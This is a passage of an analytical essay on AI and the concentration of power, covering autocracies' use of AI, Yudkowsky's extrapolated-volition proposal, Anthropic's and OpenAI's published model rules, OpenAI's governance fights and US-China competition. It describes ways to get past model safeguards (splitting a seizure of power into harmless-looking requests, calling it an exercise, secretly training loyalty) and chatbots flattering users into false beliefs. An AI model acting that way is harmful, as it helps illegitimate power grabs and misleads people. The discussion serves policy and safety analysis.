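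The historian Yuval Harari made a broader version of this argument in 2018. He thought that gathering all information in one place, which had weakened dictatorships in the twentieth century, might become their great advantage once machines could process it. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes how AI already lets states collect data and identify people automatically, on a scale that human officials could not match. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) describes a possible feedback loop in which surveillance produces data that improves AI, and better AI helps the state collect more and better data.

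Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, argue instead that AI can make a dictator's judgement worse. Officials whose careers depend on a number will falsify it, and an AI system trained on false numbers will reproduce them with high confidence. Autocracies also have fewer critics free to point out the error.

The political scientist Eddie Yang tested part of this idea. He scored 10 million posts from the Chinese social network Weibo with a model that a Chinese company used to detect politically sensitive material, according to Farrell's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023). People who expect censorship avoid saying dangerous things, so their posts give a model few examples of the language it is supposed to catch. According to Yang's abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), the AI became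 less accurate as earlier censorship increased. Adding more censored posts to the training data hardly helped, but adding uncensored posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter helped a lot.

This is good evidence about censorship but weaker evidence about harvests, because satellites can observe wheat directly. It also suggests that a dictator can remedy the problem by training his systems on what people write in freer countries. The leading AI models already learn from text from all over the world. A government that ruled the whole world, like the singleton Bostrom describes, would not have this remedy because there would be no freer countries to learn from.

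A ruler's AI might also flatter him. The newsletter Nonrival (2026) summarises a Stanford study of real conversations in which chatbots, trained to please their users, reinforced people's false beliefs. Some of those people lost relationships or careers as a result. A head of state would be harder to mislead than a lonely user because he has advisers, unless he had got rid of those who disagreed with him.

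The engineers who build an AI system have careers and families to protect, so they can be frightened into changing its forecasts. The system itself has neither, which is why it seems more reliable than a frightened official. If Mao had owned such a system in 1959 and it had forecast a famine, its engineers would have been in much the same position as Peng, and their safest choice would have been to change the forecast.

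AI would therefore probably help a dictator learn things that machines can measure, provided he wanted to know them. Mao's government got honest answers from its hydrogen bomb physicists because it badly wanted a bomb and protected the people who could say why a design would not work. Whether that precedent is encouraging or alarming depends on what the ruler wants to do. A ruler who wanted accurate harvest figures as much as that might avoid a famine, but he could also use the same methods to find critics like Peng before they spoke.

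### Succession

The Great Leap's worst policies ended while Mao was still alive. From 1960 the government let families cook at home again and grow sweet potatoes on small plots, and by 1965 it was taking only about 10% of the harvest. Early in 1962 Mao criticised himself in front of some seven thousand officials, and for a time his colleagues had more say in running the country. But they could not stop him from starting another campaign, the Cultural Revolution, in 1966. Wu Zhipu, who had inflated harvest figures, and Peng Dehuai, who had warned about the exaggeration, died after Red Guards persecuted them.

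Mao died in September 1976. Within a few years Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had purged twice, was the most powerful man in China. He turned the government away from ideological struggle and towards economic growth, and peasant families went back to farming for themselves. Deng and his allies stopped work on two kinds of battlefield nuclear warhead, and in 1985 he told the armed forces to be patient.

The party kept its monopoly on power throughout. Chinese people had not voted for the change and could not have forced it. They got it because Mao died and the man who won power after him happened to want something different. A ruler's death might not be enough if AI could keep his policies in force.

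## AI goals meant to make the builder's identity matter less

Builders can train an AI to pursue a particular goal or refuse certain orders, whereas an atomic bomb works equally well for anyone who can set it off. If they could do this reliably, it would matter less who owned the AI. The most ambitious proposal is for a superintelligence that works out what humanity as a whole would want and does that, even if its builders would have preferred something else. AI companies have tried the more modest approach of writing rules for their models, some of which are supposed to limit the company as well as its customers.

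### What people would want if they knew more

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described the ambitious version of such a goal in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He had co-founded a small institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), that hoped to build a superintelligence itself, so he was also deciding what his own team should do if it succeeded.

Yudkowsky starts with a man called Fred, who has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he believes it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would do what he asked without giving him what he wanted. If Fred knew where the diamond was, he would choose box B, and Yudkowsky calls that choice Fred's "volition". The AI would have to work out the volition of everyone alive, on questions much harder than this one.

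To do that, the AI would model each person's mind and then change the model. It would add knowledge the person lacks, give him more time or ability to think, and take account of the sort of person he would like to be. Suppose Fred has decided to murder Steve. He says Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred, which he sincerely believes is never a good reason to kill. A less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so the AI would not count the murder as something Fred wants. Because nobody grows up alone, the AI would also estimate how people's views would change as they lived and argued with one another.

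The AI would then compare the results for billions of people and act only where they agreed. This is more complicated than a majority vote, because a weak, confused preference among 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear one among 10%. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. In his example, people's distant future selves place an enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can understand. The AI should probably stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but it should not fill their lives with them. If its predictions became too uncertain or contradictory, it would call a programmer or shut down.

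This was meant to be only a beginning. The AI would work out what the wiser humanity in its model would want in its place, which might be a different AI, a legislature or nothing at all, and would then replace itself. Two days after his first version, Yudkowsky decided that the rules about agreement might make the programmers' original design too hard to replace.

### Why the programmers should not choose

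Yudkowsky did not trust programmers, himself included, to get morality right. He was writing a few decades after Black Americans had to sit at the back of the bus, and he suspected that some ordinary practice of his own time would look just as bad to later generations. Programmers who gave a superintelligence a list of ten moral principles would make their unnoticed moral errors permanent. The AI would also disregard any value they forgot to list, so if it was told to protect people from harm, it might do so by taking away their freedom.

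Yudkowsky also thought it would be unfair, writing that programmers are "ordinary shmucks" who do not deserve a larger vote than anyone else. He answers the objection that people disagree about fairness, and that a man called Dennis might think it fair for Dennis to own the world, by asking what advice people would give a programmer if they had to leave their own names out of it. Under that rule, hardly anyone would advise the programmer to listen to Dennis.

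People occasionally asked Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda's programmers built the AI. He thought that if they were careless, their AI would fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an and kill everyone in the process. But well-meaning researchers at universities and companies could make an equally fatal mistake, and he thought they were far more likely to build it first.

Yudkowsky then imagined al-Qaeda programmers who were skilled and cautious enough to succeed. They still want Islam to conquer the United States, but they fear making a mistake that would ruin Islam's future. So they ask what advice they would give to a careful American Jewish atheist who was building the same thing. They cannot tell him to obey the Qur'an, because he would ignore them. They need advice that he would also want them to follow, and Yudkowsky thinks they would end up with something like his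 own procedure, applied to everyone in the world. The programmers would expect the result to be Islamic, since they believe that people who knew enough would accept Islam. The American would expect a different result, but both could agree to the procedure without giving up their beliefs.

If every builder planned to do this, it would hardly matter who finished first, and nobody would have a reason to race or to sabotage a rival. One of Yudkowsky's aims was to choose a goal that would not give people a motive to fight over the AI. He claimed this only for builders who were not trying to take over the world and who feared their own mistakes. He wrote that he did not know whether even those builders would have something left to fight over.

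Rival governments would also have to believe each other. In 1946, Soviet officials suspected that the United States would control an international atomic authority. Chinese officials would have at least as much reason to doubt an American company's claim that its superintelligence worked for all of humanity, because they could not easily check it.

### The wrong person, in 2013

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI met Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, all three of whom doubted MIRI's strategy. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic and became its chief executive. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is a transcript of the meeting.

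Much of the talk was technical. The five argued about whether engineers had to design an AI for safety from the start, and whether anyone could understand how it reached its decisions. Karnofsky had earlier suggested that AI might work like mapping software, which shows users a plan and lets them decide whether to follow it.

About two-thirds of the way through the conversation, Yudkowsky asked Karnofsky to imagine something that worked exactly as he wanted and was as transparent as he liked, and asked whether it could still go wrong. Karnofsky said it obviously could, "if the wrong person gets their hands on it". Yudkowsky replied, "Okay, any other ways?" Steinhardt then objected to the exercise, saying researchers had much simpler problems to solve before anyone could have such a thing. The conversation turned to how researchers should choose problems and did not return to the risk of the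 wrong person having the technology.

They may still have cared. Yudkowsky had been complaining that people did not look for flaws in their own proposals, and his question tested that skill, so he was probably hoping for a less obvious answer. He had also written at length about untrustworthy builders in 2004. If nobody knows how to make a powerful AI do what its owner intends, the owner's intentions do not matter much yet.

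Karnofsky and Yudkowsky again touched on the danger indirectly. Karnofsky pointed out that people had sometimes agreed to hold back a dangerous technology until they were ready, often by letting the government take control of it. While discussing whether anyone else was working on safe AI, Yudkowsky imagined learning that the National Security Agency had a secret project far ahead of his own. That same year, Edward Snowden had revealed how much of the world's private communication the agency was collecting.

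### Choices the procedure leaves to its builder

Someone has to decide whose wishes the AI should count. Yudkowsky would start with everyone alive and let their combined volition decide whether to add chimpanzees. Infants and people with severe brain damage are harder cases, because an AI that extrapolated their minds in isolation might conclude that they did not want to become, or become again, what other people call a normal adult. A ruler could exclude people for simpler reasons, such as being foreigners or convicted criminals, and could then convict his opponents to exclude them too.

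Someone also has to decide how far to extrapolate. The al-Qaeda programmers in the story want the AI to look far enough ahead for everyone else to convert, because only about a quarter of the world was Muslim. A religious builder who expected people to lose their faith as they learned more might want to stop sooner. People who share the general aim can also disagree about the method. In the Open Philanthropy transcript, Yudkowsky said Paul Christiano was interested in a version in which the AI would predict what a person in a room would think a hundred years later. Yudkowsky thought this was the wrong question. Steinhardt replied that Christiano had never offered it as a finished solution.

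Yudkowsky conceded much of this. "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," he wrote. He hoped a wiser humanity would correct a poor starting point, but accepted that different starting points might lead to different outcomes, each of which would look best by its own standards.

People's wishes may also still conflict after all the extra thinking. The AI would then shut down, which is safe in itself but leaves other builders working on their own versions. A worse possibility is that most people agree on something terrible. Yudkowsky calls it "a real possibility" that 80% of people turn out to be selfish and vote to deprive the other 20% of any say.

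One of Yudkowsky's correspondents, a libertarian, disliked the idea that a majority could coerce anyone, and others had asked why the AI should not grant each person's own wish. Yudkowsky answered that a collective decision could later give everyone that freedom, whereas if the AI granted individual wishes from the start, people could never vote for a different arrangement. He also refused to write a bill of rights into the AI, because imposing his own list on humanity would amount to taking over the world, and because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong.

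His safeguard was a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would approve or reject the predicted outcome. The programmers could switch the AI off before it took over but could not steer it. If the first attempt came out badly, they could try another starting point, up to three in all. Choosing among three options would give them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future, and he thought a team that needed more attempts was incompetent. These limits might restrain a decent team, but a dishonest one could appoint a friend as judge and keep trying until the friend approved.

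The most serious difficulty is that a ruler who could use the method can also decline to use it. Yudkowsky did not worry much about this in 2004, because he thought people foolish enough to give a superintelligence a crude goal would mostly be too foolish to make it work. That is plausible if the person who solves the technical problem also chooses the goal. But in China's hydrogen bomb programme, Yu Min caught the wrong number in the Shanghai calculation, while Mao decided what the bomb was for. A ruler could likewise hire engineers as careful as Yu and choose the AI's goal himself.

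He would also have an easier task than someone trying to carry out Yudkowsky's plan. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article on the explanatory website Arbital, recommends the plan only for builders who are extremely confident that they can give an AI complicated goals. Following one person's orders is presumably simpler than predicting the considered wishes of billions, so anyone able to build Yudkowsky's AI could probably build an obedient one first. To carry out the plan, they would then have to give up that power voluntarily.

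### Rules for the models people use now

Nobody has built anything like Yudkowsky's proposal, but the leading companies do try to train their models to follow written principles. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character and conduct it wants from Claude, its AI model. The company says that one of the most catastrophic outcomes would be for a group of people, including its own employees or Anthropic itself, to use AI to take over the world.

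In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and tells it to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself." *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the *California Law Review*, quotes this passage and calls the constitution the most sophisticated document of its kind that any company has published. The comparison with a soldier explains the rule's purpose, since an AI that replaces people who might have disobeyed an illegal order has to be willing to refuse it too.

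Much depends on what counts as illegitimate. Anthropic suggests asking whether someone is gaining power by fair means, such as winning elections, whether courts and the press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. These questions are easy to answer about a military coup but much harder when a president declares an emergency and no court has yet ruled on it, especially for a model that has only the information its user chose to provide.

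OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) promised not to let its models erode people's participation in civic life, and said that nobody should ever use them for persecution or mass surveillance. It also ranked the instructions a model receives. Root rules, which appear only in the Spec and the detailed policies under it, come first, followed by OpenAI's own messages to the model, then those of developers who build products with it, then those of users. If the model followed this ranking, the root rules would override an improper order from an OpenAI employee.

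OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. It explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models now need good judgement in situations their instructions do not cover. It reorganised the Spec around five values, including human agency, meaning people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the basic prohibitions and the ranking had not really changed.

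One new passage comes close to rejecting Yudkowsky's method. OpenAI writes that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", or what society should choose in future, undermines human agency. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can suggest that he might regret it, but it should not act as if he had already changed his mind. OpenAI applies the same approach to its own instructions, so a model can tell the company it disagrees but should not substitute its judgement for the company's. Models must also support human efforts to correct them or shut them down.

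Yudkowsky had accepted a similar rule for ordinary life. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept his answer, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to know what Fred really wants. But Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence was too dangerous to follow this rule, since one that warned Fred about a deadly wish and then granted it anyway would be little better than a murder weapon.

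OpenAI defended its more obedient approach in March 2026, in *Our approach to the Model Spec*. Benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, it explains, and it does not want its models to pursue that goal independently. If OpenAI trained models to obey only instructions it thought were good for society, it would be judging moral questions for everyone who used them. This is a good reason to let users make decisions about their own lives. It is less reassuring when the user is a ruler, because respecting his choices may mean helping him take choices away from the people he rules, who are protected only by the prohibitions.

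### Whether the rules hold, and who can change them

Publishing a rule does not ensure that a model will follow it. In 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that the models it was selling did not yet fully match its Model Spec. That same year, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* described OpenAI's early tests with difficult prompts for each principle and reported that its models were improving.

Tests of this kind are weak evidence of how a model would act during a seizure of power, because a plotter would not announce his plan. He could ask one copy of a model to draft an emergency decree, another to write software for freezing bank accounts and a third to compile a list of judges. Each request could pass for ordinary government work. He could also call the whole thing an exercise. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI tells its models to treat the side effects of their actions as real, even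 when a task looks like a simulation, "unless explicitly instructed otherwise". A plotter with enough authority could give that instruction. The published rules would also not help if someone had secretly trained the model to be loyal to him.

The companies can change the rules too. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Spec, sets its boundaries and trains its models to respect them. A Lawfare article objects that Anthropic has borrowed the language and authority of public law for a commercial product over which it keeps the final say. Anthropic can rewrite Claude's constitution whenever it likes, whereas a national constitution limits a government partly because the government cannot rewrite it alone, and because citizens can go to court when officials break it.

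In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic has not explained who is in charge of amendments. He still thinks it is far too early to make amendments difficult, since the document is at best a second draft on some of the hardest questions people have ever faced. He is probably right, because locking in a mistake might be worse than leaving a good rule open to removal. But the protection will then be easy to remove during the years when the technology is changing fastest.

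Anthropic also gives very high priority to Claude not undermining the company's legitimate efforts to correct it, retrain it or shut it down. This is sensible, because if training has gone wrong, a model that resisted correction would keep its faults. The drawback is that although Claude is supposed to refuse to help with an illegitimate plan, its owner can then retrain it until it stops refusing. A general whose soldiers will not fire has to find others, who may also refuse, whereas an AI company would need to retrain its model only once and could then run as many copies as its computers allowed.

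Retraining a leading model takes time, computing power and skilled staff, some of whom might object or tell a journalist. The rules are public, so anyone can see what the company promised. They could therefore be a real obstacle to a single executive who wanted to use an existing model quickly and in secret. They would do much less to stop a company whose leaders all agreed to change them, or a government able to force the company to do so. In 2026 the Trump administration put heavy pressure on Anthropic to drop limits on how the armed forces could use Claude.

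## OpenAI: a laboratory founded to keep one person from controlling AI

Written rules for an AI model last only as long as its owners keep them, so some developers have tried to bind the owners too. The best-documented attempt is OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Its founders set it up as a non-profit in December 2015, largely because they feared that one person or company would control the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. By 2026 it was a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and one founder, Elon Musk, had sued two of the others, accusing them of abandoning the charity.

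The lawsuit made many of the founders' private emails public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them in order. They are fairly good evidence of what the founders wanted, since most were not written to impress the public.

### The fear of DeepMind

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Altman thought nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and he wanted someone other than Google to do it first. Google had bought DeepMind, a London laboratory led by Demis Hassabis, the year before. Altman suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit.

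A month later Altman proposed that he, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz govern it. They would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world whenever the answer was not obvious. Musk replied, "Agree on all". The board was never formed, but it is striking that two people worried about concentrated power were content to leave such decisions to five people, four of them billionaires.

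Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind, Hassabis's laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He gave no evidence that DeepMind held this philosophy. In April he said that he and the other founders had created OpenAI so that no one company or person would control AI's power.

Their remedy was to spread the technology widely. Greg Brockman, another founder, hoped that many AI agents of similar ability would keep any one bad actor in check. But in January 2016, less than a month after the launch, Ilya Sutskever, the research director, told the others that they should become less open as they got closer to building AI. He thought "Open" meant that everyone should benefit from the results, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk answered, "Yup". A sensible safety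 argument for this is that publishing the design of a dangerous system would help careless people build it. But the public would also have to trust OpenAI more as it got closer to building AI, because they would see less of its work.

### The letter of September 2017

By the summer of 2017 the founders thought a non-profit could not raise enough money. Sutskever wanted to increase OpenAI's stock of graphics processors from 600 to 5,000, and guessed that AGI would ultimately need up to $10 billion of hardware. The founders agreed to create a for-profit company and spent about six weeks negotiating over who would run it.

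Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own more than half of the shares. In emails that OpenAI (2024) published, he proposed to appoint four directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but he expected this to change quickly as the board grew. On a board of sixteen, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes. He wrote that "we should probably lose" if everyone else they had invited to join was against them.

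Musk's proposal fell far short of a demand to rule the world, but its rule for adding directors was a problem because it required all but one of the existing directors to agree. On a board of seven, any two of Musk's four appointees could have blocked every new director, letting him keep his majority for as long as he liked.

Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman on 20 September, telling Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want this, but he had also insisted on being chief executive, a job he said he hated, so that everyone would know he was in charge. They pointed out that he feared Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship, and that it made no sense to respond by creating a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

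Musk had told them their power to quit would protect them. They disagreed, because a company close to AGI would matter much more than any individual who might leave. They also admitted they had kept quiet about control partly because they expected to make money within two or three years.

They also doubted Altman. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* recounts that they asked him whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it related to his political goals. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the non-profit. Musk ended the discussions and refused to give more money until the others committed to staying.

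OpenAI published this correspondence while Musk was suing it, so it had a strong motive to choose emails that made him look bad. But his proposal for the board is in his own words, and the letter is unflattering to all four men. OpenAI also acknowledges in *The truth Elon left out* that Brockman and Sutskever preferred a for-profit company with a public mission, though it says they were open to remaining a non-profit if it could raise enough money.

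Musk left the board in February 2018, after telling his colleagues that OpenAI would certainly fail against Google without drastic changes.

### The Charter and the profit cap

In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any project that shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This was meant to avoid a race in which the leading laboratories skipped safety work to finish first. Brockman had made the same argument to Musk in January, writing, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies."

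However, only OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies, and the Charter gives nobody else the power to overrule it. OpenAI can always doubt the rival's values or its chances of success, and it has continued to compete.

In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm under the non-profit's control and capped investors' returns, at 100 times their investment for the first investors. The non-profit would get anything above the cap. A cap that high would matter only if OpenAI became enormously valuable, as a company that built AGI might well do. The board could also cancel all the shares if safety required it. In a 2022 message to Musk, Altman said he had seen no other way to raise the capital and still be able to "give the AGI to humanity".

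### Five days in November 2023

The non-profit's directors had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023, four of the six, including Sutskever, fired Altman and announced that he had not been consistently candid with them. Sutskever later testified that he had prepared a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of a pattern of lying.

The directors gave the staff almost no further explanation. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever himself, signed a letter threatening to go. Many of them also stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him had agreed to give up their seats.

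Musk had been right in 2017 that the power to leave would matter a great deal. He had imagined it protecting people from a chief executive, but the employees used it to bring one back. The directors had legal authority but could not make anyone work for them. If Microsoft had hired all the employees, the directors would have been left in charge of a charity with very few researchers.

The old directors may have been wrong to remove Altman. A law firm hired by the new board concluded in 2024 that they had lost trust in him, that they had not acted out of concern about the safety of OpenAI's products, and that his conduct did not require his removal. The employees may have saved a good company from a bad decision, but they would have had the same power to reverse the decision if the directors had been right.

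### The restructuring of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan under which the non-profit would keep shares in the business but lose control of it. Former employees and charities objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, looked into the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control.

The company completed a different restructuring that October. Its business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' profits. Investors exchanged their capped interests for ordinary shares, which have no cap on returns. According to 中财网's *OpenAI IPO治理风险巨大 投资者警惕非营利控制* (2026), a Chinese financial news article, the non-profit received 26% of the company and a special class of shares that lets it choose almost the entire board. The non-profit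 also has the final say on safety and security, and could sell its ordinary shares without losing control.

These powers are considerable on paper. But when the restructuring took effect, nearly all of the non-profit's directors also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to supervise. A director who had approved a risky plan for the company would have had to change his mind to oppose it at the non-profit.

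The attorneys general were a more independent check, and they had authority because the founders had registered a charity in 2015. That registration probably did more to preserve the non-profit's control than the Charter or the profit cap. California's attorney general approved the restructuring with strict conditions and, by July 2026, was investigating OpenAI.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024, after starting his own AI company, xAI. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust and enriching themselves, and accused Microsoft of helping. OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had attached no conditions to the $38 million he gave OpenAI, that he had himself supported a for-profit company, and that he was trying to damage a competitor.

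Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Microsoft could have been forced to give the non-profit up to $150 billion if Musk had won. Musk also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and dismantle the for-profit business.

On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case. eWeek's *Elon Musk Loses OpenAI Lawsuit After Jury Says He Sued ‘Too Late’* gives the time limits as three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk called this a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal, according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The verdict still stood in late November. Apple has already settled a separate case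 in which Musk's companies accuse OpenAI of conspiring with it to monopolise the chatbot market. The case against OpenAI goes to a jury in Texas in March 2027, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026) reports.

So the trial never settled whether OpenAI had broken its founding promise. Time limits on lawsuits are fair to defendants, who should not have to answer forever for old decisions, but they work badly when the change is gradual. In 2019 the for-profit arm was small, and a donor could reasonably have waited to see how it turned out. By the time the business had grown enough to justify a lawsuit, he had lost the right to sue. OpenAI was founded to benefit the public, but members of the public generally cannot sue to enforce a charity's purpose and have to rely on an attorney general.

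### Anthropic's trustees

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and tried a different arrangement. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a trust of five people with no financial stake in the company who can choose and remove some of its directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees hold a special class of shares that at first let them elect one of five directors, then two, and eventually three. Directors they had elected became a majority in 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board, which Anthropic lists as having seven members.

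The trustees also advise the company, but they do not run it. To stop a project, they would have to persuade or replace the directors they had appointed. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, so the company has some influence over who supervises it. A large enough supermajority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, which is a reasonable precaution against foolish trustees but also lets the owners loosen the restraint on the company.

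Anthropic has kept its promise to give the trustees a majority. Outsiders don't know what would happen if the trustees used it against the founders, because no such conflict has become public. Like Anthropic's trustees, OpenAI's independent directors held no shares in their company in 2023. That probably made their judgement more impartial, but it didn't stop the staff from threatening to leave, and Anthropic's trustees could face the same threat. They may also face more pressure from investors, since *OpenAI Has Filed For an IPO* (Barmann, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced plans to sell shares to the public before OpenAI did.

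### Capital or hidden restraint

The simplest explanation of OpenAI's history is that its founders meant what they said and then needed money. They gave up on a pure non-profit when they saw what the hardware would cost, and they dropped the profit cap when they needed more investment. Microsoft alone invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, more than Sutskever had expected the hardware for AGI to cost. In June 2026 OpenAI, then valued at $852 billion, filed confidentially to go public, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*.

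OpenAI could have done all this in good faith. If it had refused the money, it might have kept its principles but left the field to Google, which its founders had wanted to prevent. But the need for money explains only part of what happened. Musk could have paid for the hardware in 2017 without being chief executive, and the negotiations broke down over control.

The remaining structures may be working out of public view. A chief executive who knows that the non-profit can replace his board may never propose a plan it would reject, and a safety committee may delay a model without announcing it. Outsiders could not distinguish this from directors approving everything Altman put in front of them. A published refusal, or a director who resigned and gave reasons, would help to show which is happening. Without such evidence, the need for capital explains more than these structures do, especially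 since the directors who openly used their strongest power lost most of their seats within a week. But that was one badly prepared attempt, and they might have won if they had explained themselves to the staff.

### What a sincere motive is worth

The founders expressed their fear of an AI dictatorship in private emails to one another as well as in public, which suggests that the fear was real. They nearly always feared someone other than themselves. Musk feared Hassabis, while Sutskever and Brockman feared Musk, and Sutskever later tried to remove Altman. Their sincerity should be little comfort to everyone else, because a person who sincerely fears what a rival would do with AGI has a strong reason to want control of it himself.

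In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman offered to make themselves easy to fire. The offer was more useful than another statement about benefiting humanity, but its effect would have depended on who had the right to fire them. Two of the four men in that exchange later left OpenAI, Musk in 2018 and Sutskever in 2024, and any good intentions they had could not bind those who stayed.

The founders did not necessarily expect to make the final decisions themselves. In July 2017, after Musk sent round an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI, Brockman replied with a three-step path for OpenAI. It would be a non-profit until the end of the year, a for-profit from 2018, and then a "Government project", with two question marks in place of a date.

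## Chinese or American control of advanced AI

Many people in Washington and in the AI companies think the United States has to build the most powerful AI before China does, because the Chinese Communist Party would misuse it more than an American government or company would. They are probably right about the party, but that doesn't mean Americans should build AI as fast as they can. Speed brings its own risks, and an American lead might do little for people in China, who have the most to fear from the party.

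### The case for staying ahead

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued in several essays for an American lead in AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* quotes, he wrote that "AI-powered authoritarianism seems too terrible to contemplate". He proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its own supply of chips, build AI quickly, and keep chips and chip-making machines away from its adversaries. The coalition would use its lead to gain military superiority, and would share AI's benefits with countries that supported it.

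Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) describes how AI could replace the people who might refuse an autocrat's orders. Swarms of armed drones could follow every citizen. An AI that read everyone's messages could list the people who disagreed with the government, including those who had never said so. A chatbot that had known someone for years could gradually persuade them to be loyal. The ruler could also get political strategy from an AI adviser, which Amodei calls a "virtual Bismarck".

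Any government might want these tools, but Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party because China is second only to the United States in AI and already has an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Chinese citizens cannot vote the party out, its censors decide what newspapers print, and its judges answer to it. In Xinjiang, the police have used facial recognition, biometric data and phone surveillance against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, and have held huge numbers of them in camps. An American president who tried this would at least have to contend with the courts, the newspapers and the next election.

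Amodei ranks democracies with advanced AI as the second greatest danger, ahead of AI companies such as his own. He would forbid democracies to use AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home. His *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, also proposes banning the use of fully autonomous weapons against Americans and giving anyone facing government action the right to use AI as capable as the government's. Countries would have to accept similar safeguards to join the coalition he proposes. A critic in the magazine Current Affairs still thinks he divides the world too simply into good democracies and bad autocracies, and objects that he is helping to arm the most lethal military in the world.

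### What losing to China would mean

People who warn about losing to China have different outcomes in mind. In *China Derangement Syndrome*, Panickssery distinguishes three. China might use AI to overthrow Western governments. It might become so rich and admired that other countries copied its system. Or it might only make its own government impossible to overthrow. Panickssery thinks the fear of conquest is unfounded because he does not see China as an aggressive country.

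Amodei fears conquest. He compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He doubts that nuclear weapons would protect such a country, because AI might find its submarines or attack the satellites it uses to detect missile launches. Panickssery's view is harder to accept in Taipei than in San Francisco, because the Chinese government claims Taiwan and has never ruled out taking it by force.

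The Chinese Communist Party can repress its own citizens with AI that recognises faces and reads messages, even if American companies have better models. Amodei accepts that AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome within China. An American lead would help Chinese citizens only if the United States used it to bargain with the party or weaken it, and Amodei wants democratic intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A Chinese leader who read that would have a good reason to race for advanced AI, even if he had no interest in ruling anyone abroad.

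### Facial recognition and protest

Some of the best evidence that AI already helps the party concerns facial recognition. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) compared records of unrest across China with local police purchases. Their data included 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly three million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. Police bought more facial-recognition AI in the three months after unrest, and more high-resolution cameras to go with it.

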